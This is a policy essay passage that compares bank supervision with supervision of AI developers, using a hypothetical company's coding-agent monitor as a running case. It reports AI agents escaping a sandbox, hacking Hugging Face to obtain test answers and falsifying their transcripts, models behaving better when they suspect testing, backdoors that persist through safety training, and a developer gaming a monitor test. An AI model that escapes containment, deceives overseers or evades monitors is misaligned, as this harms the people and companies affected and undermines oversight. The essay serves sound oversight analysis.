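Examiners can still hold a developer to its own rules. If Calder's policy requires the monitor to catch at least 90 per cent of planted actions, catching 61 per cent is a clear failure. If the policy gave no figure, or set it at 50 per cent, the examiners would have to argue from other developers' results, which a horizontal examination could provide. But the industry's usual practice might be inadequate, and a developer with a lax policy would find it easier to pass.

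The essay on continuous supervision argues that the lack of agreed measures favours flexible supervision over fixed rules. This is right in that examiners can discover that a test is outdated before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. But Calder would have more grounds to dispute a finding based on the examiners' judgment than one based on a recognised standard, and a court would have less basis for reviewing that finding.

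#### When the model suspects a test

Calder also claims that the model rarely exceeds its instructions. The model did so in 0.2 per cent of test tasks and in about 0.7 per cent of the sampled pilot sessions. Two cases are too few to establish a real difference, but one is plausible because recent models often suspect that they are being tested and may behave better when they do.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported related evidence in August 2026. They gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such recognition is no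 longer visible in newer models and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Examiners cannot rule out that a model recognised a test just because it never mentions one. If the model may have recognised the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. A bad result is usually more informative, but it is not conclusive, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something it would otherwise avoid.

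Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Calder's examiners did this when they read ordinary pilot sessions. They could also repeat some test tasks from an engineer's normal account and compare the results. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. The pilot logs cannot show, for example, how the model would use a permission that no engineer has given it. Examiners need tests for those situations, and can use the real sessions to judge how far to trust the tests.

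#### The finding

The examiners' concern is that Calder approved the rollout based on tests of an earlier version, in sessions much shorter than real ones. They do not have to prove that the model is dangerous to raise this. It happened because Calder has no rule requiring new tests after further training. As a result, the monitor could miss about two in five harmful actions by a model that can change the company's training code. The corrective action is for Calder to repeat the tests on the version it will deploy, in sessions of realistic length, and to withhold permission to start training runs until the monitor meets Calder's own 90 per cent standard. Calder's head of safety commits to a date.

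An AI supervisor could not adopt the Federal Reserve's current threshold for a finding of this kind unchanged. Under the April 2026 principles, a weakness in a bank's safety meets the threshold only if it threatens or has caused significant harm to the bank's own financial condition. An AI model that helps someone attack a power grid might hurt thousands of people before its developer lost any money.

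A bank examination would also be too slow, because a full one can take twelve weeks and Calder changed its model substantially in three. The supervisor would probably have to examine Calder's testing procedure months before a rollout, and then spend only a few days checking that staff had applied it to the final version.

### Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

The nearest real cases are reviews by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, both inside the company and outside it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critical draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment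 (METR, 2025).

METR reviewed another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. This time its reviewers could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly, but that further analysis would improve parts of the report.

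METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that people are known to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possible danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

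METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Bank examiners would probably still have written a finding, because a firm that reaches the right answer from inadequate evidence may get the next one wrong. Examiners working before deployment would also have lacked much of the evidence METR used.

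METR's handling of the draft resembles the discussion of preliminary findings at a bank, except that it was public. Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the expected changes, so readers can see what the reviewers thought of the report as they first received it. A bank's customers normally can't see the equivalent, because examination findings are confidential.

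All these reviews began with a case the developer had written. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the closest thing so far to a horizontal examination, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and how the companies monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

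This is a more serious conclusion than METR reached about any of Anthropic's reports, although "plausibly" does not specify how likely such an event was. METR had more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, and it wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of internal use. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and METR could not have compelled them to. The OCC, by contrast, tells its examiners to begin verifying a bank's accounts directly when the bank's managers restrict access to its records.

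## Monitoring between examinations

An examination shows how a firm worked during a few weeks of the year. For the rest of the year, supervisors rely on continuous monitoring, which consists of scheduled reports, automated data feeds, regular meetings, unscheduled questions and, at some firms, staff who work on site.

### How supervisors keep watch

Large US banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines, risk management and internal controls. The daily reports cover items that can change overnight, such as cash, while most information about loans can be reported less often. These reports are easy to collect and compare, but they only cover what somebody thought to ask about in advance. Marlow's monthly figures show how much it has lent to office builders, but they have no line for missing valuations.

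Meetings and unscheduled questions fill part of this gap. The Federal Reserve's dedicated teams meet people at every level of a bank, from directors to business specialists. Because they follow the same bank continuously, they can notice when an answer doesn't fit what they already know. One of Marlow's supervisors might see that the bank's office lending doubled in a year while its spending on valuers did not rise, and call the finance department to ask why. But the team depends on the bank's employees to select and explain most of what it sees, and managers can hide things from it by talking in person.

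Automated feeds are useful when there is too much data for people to read. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, collects records of trading across US securities markets. Its software searches them for signs of manipulation, such as a trader placing large orders and cancelling them once the price has moved. This works because the records have a standard format and investigators already know what to look for. The software is much less likely to detect a new kind of manipulation, and it cannot ask a trader to explain an order.

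The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, relies more on physical presence and normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They read the control-room logs, attend planning meetings and walk around the plant to compare the equipment with the records. Federal rules give them access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" and forbid plant staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. A resident inspector can therefore notice a leaking pump that nobody has reported, though two people can watch only a small part of a plant at any time.

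The OCC keeps staff permanently at the largest banks, while British regulators generally do not. Being on site matters less when most of the work happens on computers, as it does at both banks and AI developers, so a supervisor could do much of the monitoring of an AI developer remotely. The main exception is work that requires direct access to a model's parameters, which a developer would not want to send outside its own secure systems.

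### How long a problem goes unnoticed

Suppose a problem starts at a random moment and continues until a supervisor finds it. If the supervisor checks every *T* months and always recognises the problem, the delay in finding it is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T* months, so the average is *T*/2. If the checks come at completely random times, but once every *T* months on average, the average delay rises to *T*, because the gaps between checks vary in length and a problem is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one.

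A supervisor can also make one visit on a random day in each period, which gives an average delay of 7*T*/12. With one check a year, the three schedules compare as follows:

| Timing of checks | Average delay | Chance that a six-month problem ends unseen | Can the firm predict the next check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date every year | 6 months | 50% | Yes |
| One random day in each calendar year | 7 months | 52% | Partly |
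| Completely random, averaging one a year | 12 months | 61% | No |

Checking on one random day each year adds only a month of delay, but after a visit early in the year the firm knows that nobody will return until January. Completely random checks avoid this but leave some very long gaps. These figures assume that the firm behaves the same way whatever the schedule. Scheduled checks may never catch a firm that can hide a problem on known dates.

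*Unwatched Pollution* (2021), by the economist Eric Zou, found evidence of such behaviour. Many US air-quality monitors took readings only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency had published in advance. Zou used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days in the same places, and found that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Weekly traffic patterns cannot explain this, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. The difference was largest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The average effect is small, but cleaning a city's air for a day is much harder than tidying a set of files before an announced visit.

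AI developers change their models quickly compared with any of these schedules. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and February 2026, or about one every three months. An annual examination would find a flaw in a developer's testing after six months on average, by which time two more models might have passed the same flawed tests.

Some of the most important periods are even shorter. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A supervisor who checked every three months would have about a 15 per cent chance of arriving during any given wait. An AI supervisor would therefore need developers to notify it of relevant events, in addition to scheduled checks.

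### Deadlines for reporting incidents

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them. The deadlines vary widely:

| Law or bill | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
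| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most severe categories |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| California AB 1 (proposed) | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are at imminent risk |

A developer often knows little about an incident on the first day. The EU rules for high-risk systems allow for this by accepting an incomplete first report and a full one later, as *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* explains. AB 1's one-hour deadline would probably work only if the first report could also be incomplete, because engineers cannot explain an attack while they are still trying to stop it.

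### The Hugging Face incident

A short reporting deadline makes no difference if the law does not cover the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

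Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may not have had to report this under any of the three state laws. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. In California, the harm requirement was a late concession. A State Assembly analysis lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

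The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* has since reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that some falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to establish. The test was also meant to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

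The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still in dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. OpenAI could reply that this describes a future model, not the ones involved. In addition, SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model above its compute threshold, and LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in was above it.

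OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, although its duty to do so was also uncertain. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. The only relevant one here is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The unreleased model was probably also outside the Act's scope because it was not on the EU market. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, when the incident was already under way.

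OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. If so, which incidents the AI Office learns about depends on how each company interprets the Act.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says AB 1 would expand the definition to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. LawAI recommends listing events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such events are a better trigger for reporting than catastrophic risk, because officials need the report partly to judge that risk.

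### What an incident report leaves out

SB 53 requires little information even when an incident qualifies for reporting. According to LawAI, the developer only has to report when the incident happened, why the law covers it, and whether the model was in internal use, along with a "short and plain" account of events. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they conclude that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

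The missing details would change how worrying the Hugging Face incident looks. Arnold and Llerena ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A bank supervisor could ask a bank such questions the same day. AB 1 would let Cal OES get some answers through emergency orders, which could require a developer to disclose information about an incident.

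A developer also cannot report incidents it has not noticed, and a reporting duty alone may even reward it for not looking. LawAI therefore proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also proposes that developers report near misses. Supervisors could learn from an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox, even though the attempt did no damage.

### Periodic risk reports

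Risk reports are meant to reveal dangers before an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. However, the developer decides which assessments to carry out, so if Calder tests its coding agent less thoroughly, it has less to report. The summaries are also confidential, and LawAI finds that the law does not authorise Cal OES to share them, even with the federal government.

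Anthropic voluntarily publishes much fuller reports, but they have the same basic limit. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

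The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. That delay makes a periodic report a poor way to decide whether to deploy a particular model within days. The report can still be worth the wait, because staff who write to a regular schedule have less reason to rush than staff who must finish before a product launch.

### Notice of training runs

A supervisor would learn of a new model earlier if developers had to announce large training runs. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a related duty in US law. Stanton reports that companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally.

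A notice of planned compute can soon be out of date. Calder's first notice would have missed the reinforcement learning that later nearly tripled its total compute, so a supervisor would need a second one. Neither notice would show what the model can do, so a supervisor would mainly use notices to decide when to start asking about tests.

California's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, would track computing power more closely. According to Newsweek, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide it among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. The verifier's hardest task may be deciding what belongs in each category, since a developer could describe the same experiment as safety work or as a way to make the model more useful.

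### Records of internal deployment

The closest AI equivalent of FINRA's trade data would be the logs of a developer's own agents. A daily feed could show how many agents are running, what they have permission to do and how often the developer's monitor has raised an alert. Supervisors could then follow a model's use inside the company without waiting for the next risk report.

The number of alerts can fall because the monitor is missing more harmful actions. Suppose Calder's agents take 200 harmful actions a month. In short sessions the monitor catches 93 per cent of them and raises 186 alerts. If engineers switch to long sessions, the monitor catches only 61 per cent and raises 122, so Calder would seem safer to the supervisor even though its agents take just as many harmful actions. The supervisor would need to repeat the test with planted actions regularly to know what a fall in alerts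 means. Models have also become harder to oversee by reading their reasoning.

Unlike the air-quality monitors in Zou's study, complete logs let a supervisor sample sessions from any past day, so a company cannot behave well only on the days it knows will be checked. This works only if the logs are accurate. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts, so developers would have to record agents' actions in a system that the agents cannot change. Developers would also have to keep the records, and LawAI suggests keeping those of incidents for five years.

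### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the AI counterpart of resident inspectors. Amodei, who cites the banking precedent, wants them to verify that a developer follows its safety practices, to report incidents and to help assess the alignment of models. They would examine the training process as well as the finished product. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to accepting them. In November he called for a law requiring every frontier company to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

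Anthropic chose its first evaluators itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

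METR reports to the public. Anthropic has given up the right to block publication but can demand redactions, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic described the grounds for redaction as narrow and set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

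Anthropic used this right in the first major assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, a broader right than the categories Anthropic had announced. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but readers must take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

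If evaluators also reported to a public supervisor, they could give it the full evidence in confidence, as bank examiners and resident inspectors do within their agencies. Competitors would not see the evidence, so Anthropic's reason for most of the redactions would not apply. The public could still get a redacted version.

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, which could no longer choose their own. This should make it easier for the evaluators to be independent. They could also help with incidents that a developer has overlooked or decided not to report, if they can go to officials without the company's permission.

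Evaluators with employee-like access still miss some things. Six people cannot follow all the work of a frontier developer, and much of what they learn depends on which meetings they attend and what employees choose to mention. They also need to know how to interpret what they learn. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, believes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers both saw the redacted evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

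## Making firms fix what supervisors find

An embedded evaluator who finds a flaw in a developer's testing can report it but cannot make the developer correct it. A bank supervisor can make a bank correct problems through escalating steps, from informal advice to closing the bank.

### The ladder of responses

The table sets out the steps for US banks, mostly as the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes them.

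| Step | What the agency does | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Points out a weakness in writing | The bank may ignore it |
| Supervisory finding | Requires a correction by a set date | Stricter steps may follow if the bank misses the date |
| Lower rating | Gives a worse score to one area or the whole bank | Higher insurance premiums and closer supervision |
| Memorandum of understanding | Signs an agreement with the bank, usually confidential, on what it will correct | A formal order may follow if the bank fails to comply |
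| Cease-and-desist order | Orders the bank to stop or correct a practice, usually in public | A federal court can enforce the order |
| Fine | Charges a penalty, often for each day a violation lasts | The bank loses money, and managers can face fines too |
| Limit on activity | Restricts a line of business, refuses a merger or demands more capital | The bank loses business |
| Closure | Puts the bank into receivership or ends its deposit insurance | The owners lose the bank |

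The OCC usually escalates one step at a time, using "the least degree of OCC intervention" that will fix the problem. It moves faster with large banks, and it can skip steps when a bank may be about to fail.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic argument for this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the steps as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should settle most problems there. Many firms will cooperate with officials who expect them to, while an inspector who starts with fines may teach them to hide their problems. A firm that refuses to cooperate faces a harsher step, but moves back down if it changes its mind. Persuasion works partly because managers know that continued refusal can lead to the harshest penalties at the top.

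Intermediate sanctions, which the early OCC lacked, make the threat of escalation believable. But officials also have to notice when a firm is only pretending to cooperate, and then escalate. Starting with advice makes little sense if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

### One finding from wording to closure

The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires each finding to address one concern, so Marlow's examiners write about the missing valuations and leave out a complaint about the credit committee's minutes. They trace the cause to the bank's software, which lets an officer leave the valuation field blank. Marlow's head of lending commits to a new procedure by 30 June and to valuing the existing buildings by 30 September.

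Marlow's first plan is to retrain its loan officers. The examiners object that the officers already knew they had to get valuations. Hsu mentions that supervisors sometimes criticise banks for this kind of "check the box" remediation. The second plan is better because the software will block any office loan without a recent valuation, and only the risk department can grant an exception.

In July, Marlow's internal auditors test the new procedure, and then the examiners test it themselves. The examiners try to enter a loan without a valuation, and the software rejects it. They also draw 59 files at random from the loans made since the change. All 59 have a valuation, so the examiners can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the new loans lack one. In October, they check that Marlow has valued the older buildings and set money aside where a building is worth less than the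 loan.

The OCC now tells examiners to close a finding once they have confirmed that the fix is in place and works. They may not wait to see whether it lasts. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026) describes this change as settling a "key sticking point" for banks. If the problem returns within three years, the OCC labels the new finding a repeat. Early closure spares the bank a long wait, but a procedure may work while everybody is watching and lapse when lending gets busy. At Marlow, a second sample six months later would take an examiner only a few days.

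### When a firm gains by delaying

Suppose that skipping valuations helps Marlow win loans and earns it an extra $400,000 a month. The correction will cost the same whenever Marlow makes it. If the bank ignores its deadline, there is some chance that the supervisor will fine it:

gain from delay = (extra profit per month × months of delay) − (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

With a six-month delay and a 25 per cent chance of a $6 million fine, the expected gain is $2.4 million − $1.5 million = $0.9 million. Delay loses money only when the chance of a fine is above 40 per cent. The calculation leaves out future loan losses, which managers can easily underestimate while borrowers are still paying.

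The supervisor could raise the fine or impose it more reliably. It could also stop Marlow from making new office loans until it completes the correction. Marlow would then lose the profit from new office lending while it delayed, so its managers would want to finish quickly.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, which Reuters reported was three times the average for a bank its size. It took deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. SVB did not have to count most of this loss in its capital unless it sold the bonds, so it appeared to have plenty of capital. Tarullo notes that at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion at the end of 2022. Because 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, customers had good reason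 to leave at the first sign of trouble.

The dates below come mainly from two chapters of the Federal Reserve's own review, a general one on its supervision (Federal Reserve) and *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB's parent company moves into the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks |
| May 2021 | The previous supervisors rate the bank 2, or satisfactory, as in earlier years |
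| 2 November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity; it considers a lower governance rating but postpones the decision |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | SVB's own stress test shows that it could not raise enough cash in a crisis; supervisors issue no new finding |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors lower the overall rating to 3 and plan a memorandum of understanding |
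| October 2022 | SVB changes the assumptions in its stress test, which shrinks the shortfall |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding that SVB's interest-rate model is unreliable |
| 8–10 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and loses over $40 billion of deposits in a day; regulators close it |

The supervisors saw much of the trouble at SVB but mostly demanded paperwork. The May 2022 letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator gave SVB until 31 August to produce plans and compare its practices with those expected of a large bank. It did not require SVB to hold more cash or reduce its exposure to interest rates. The supervisors also expected SVB's internal auditors to confirm that the corrections worked, although one of the letter's three findings was that internal audit was ineffective.

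The supervisors also accepted SVB's explanations too readily. They agreed with its managers that the shortfall over 30 days was "operational", meaning that SVB owned enough assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly. The shortfall was about $18 billion by the end of August. In October SVB changed two assumptions, which lowered its estimate of the cash it needed by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew about the change and planned to assess it in a 2023 review. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, and he is right, because the new assumptions did not help SVB pay its depositors.

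Escalation was slow. The memorandum of understanding needed agreement from several groups of officials, who also waited to see whether new examinations would add to it. It was still a draft when SVB failed almost seven months later. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. They had dropped an earlier memorandum, on information technology, because they thought policymakers would not support it.

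Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had neither ranked their findings nor aimed them at the risks that brought SVB down. The open findings partly support him. About a dozen concerned information technology and data, and only one concerned interest rates. However, six concerned liquidity, including one from November 2021 about SVB's plan for raising emergency cash. SVB had only partly corrected that problem when it failed, and the reviewers thought its lack of preparation might help explain how fast it collapsed.

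The reviewers concluded that in 2022 supervisors could have sought an enforcement action to limit SVB's risks while it made corrections. That might not have saved the bank, because its bonds were already losing value, but it could have made SVB arrange emergency borrowing. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and only about six weeks for the review. Tarullo adds that the published records do not make clear whether SVB's supervisors or their superiors caused most of the delay.

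### Narrower findings and fewer supervisors

Regulators appointed by President Trump concluded that examiners should spend less time on process. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that limits findings to violations of banking law and departures from prudent practice. A departure counts only if it has caused, or "could reasonably be expected to" cause, material financial harm to the bank or a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

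For lesser weaknesses, OCC examiners can offer only an "observation". They may not ask for a plan, track the bank's response or turn the observation into a finding just because the bank ignored it. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC began reviewing its open findings in February. The FDIC is closing old findings that do not meet the new standard.

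The OCC and FDIC can now issue an order against an "unsafe or unsound practice" only if serious harm is "likely" or has already happened. Marlow's examiners could probably justify their finding, because a fall in rents is foreseeable. But if a fall was not likely, and Marlow had broken no law, the OCC might be unable to order a correction. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the two agencies also confirm that failing to correct a finding is not in itself an unsafe practice. The OCC could still propose a memorandum of understanding, but Marlow's managers would have less to fear from delay.

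Reuters' *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026) reports that the three agencies have also proposed giving less weight in a bank's ratings to how well it is managed. The Federal Reserve has told examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem has been corrected, if the auditors are good enough. It also plans to cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent, according to Reuters' *As Fed leashes bank examiners, Wall Street pushes for more wins*.

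The regulators argue that examiners had become preoccupied with minor problems, and that clearer standards will make findings more consistent and let banks concentrate on serious risks. The administration also blames red tape for holding back lending. Critics reply that weak controls often come before financial losses, so examiners who wait for evidence of material harm may act too late. The OCC and FDIC answered that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. They also said the new standard would have allowed a finding about SVB's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022.

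They are probably right about that finding, and it would have been more useful than several of those SVB received. But SVB's supervisors were slow partly because they thought they needed more evidence, and the new rule requires even more. Supervisors cut SVB's overall rating only once, in August 2022, because of its poor management score. Its scores for capital and earnings were satisfactory, so under the proposed ratings SVB might have kept a satisfactory overall rating until it failed.

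### What a developer can do about a faulty model

A bank can usually correct a bad lending practice by changing its procedures, but an AI developer may also have to change the model, or change who can use it and for what. The law determines whether an official could order these changes, but the practical options are much the same whatever the law allows.

| Measure | Example at Calder | What can still go wrong |
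|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Remove the coding agent's permission to start training runs | The agent can still do harm with its other permissions |
| Add safeguards | Improve the monitor, or have a person approve risky actions | The monitor misses some actions, and tired staff approve too much |
| Withdraw a version | Return to the previous model | The older model may have faults of its own |
| Stop internal use | Shut down the agent throughout the company | Staff may keep using it for "testing" |
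| Retrain | Train the model not to exceed its instructions | The fault may remain but become harder to see |

The first four can take effect within hours or days if the model runs on the developer's own computers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Retraining takes longer, and its results are harder to check. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A model that passes a test it previously failed may therefore have learned only to pass that test.

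A sensible order is to limit access first and then work on a lasting correction. The limit protects people in the meantime and gives the developer a reason to hurry, as the lending freeze did at Marlow.

### Closing the finding at Calder

Calder's monitor caught 61 per cent of the harmful actions planted in long sessions, below the company's own standard of 90 per cent. Until the monitor meets that standard, the agent may not start training runs, and an engineer must approve every change the agent makes to the training code.

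Two months later Calder reports that the monitor catches 94 out of 100 planted actions. The examiners read the test sessions and find that Calder's staff planted every action in the first twenty minutes, when the monitor had always done well. Like SVB, Calder has changed the test without fixing the problem. Its engineers then discover that the monitor loses track of the original instructions as a session goes on. They make it read each session in overlapping parts, with the instructions repeated at the start of each.

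The examiners now need a test that Calder cannot pass by luck. They write 300 new harmful actions of many kinds, which Calder has not seen, and spread them through sessions of several hours. They use the version of the agent that engineers will get. If the monitor's true catch rate is *r*, and each catch is independent of the others, then:

chance of catching exactly *k* of 300 = C(300, *k*) × *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

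Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* actions from 300. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 279 to 300 gives the chance of catching at least 279. This is just under 5 per cent for a monitor with a true catch rate of 90 per cent, and about 95 per cent for one with a true catch rate of 95 per cent. The examiners therefore set the pass mark at 279, or 93 per cent.

The examiners could have planted only 29 actions and required the monitor to catch them all. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of such actions would be just as unlikely to pass, but one that catches 95 per cent would fail about three times out of four. The examiners also run the monitor on 1,000 ordinary sessions, because a monitor that raised an alert in every session would catch everything and be useless. Calder's staff must be able to review all the alerts the monitor raises.

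The monitor catches 284 of the 300 actions and raises a manageable number of alerts. A bank examiner following the OCC's new policy might close the finding at this point. Calder's examiners keep it open because the original cause was the lack of a rule requiring new tests after further training, and a single test cannot show that staff will follow the new rule. They wait five weeks for the next round of training. The records show that staff repeated the test before giving the new version any permissions, so the examiners close the finding.

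Calder now meets its own standard, but the agent may still be dangerous. If the agent takes 200 harmful actions a month and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them, about ten will get past it. If the examiners think that is too many, they need a new finding about the standard itself.

### Why developers cannot recall open weights

All the measures in the table rely on the developer controlling every copy of the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off or add a safeguard for all customers at once. But if the developer releases the weights (the trained parameters), users can run their own copies without the developer.

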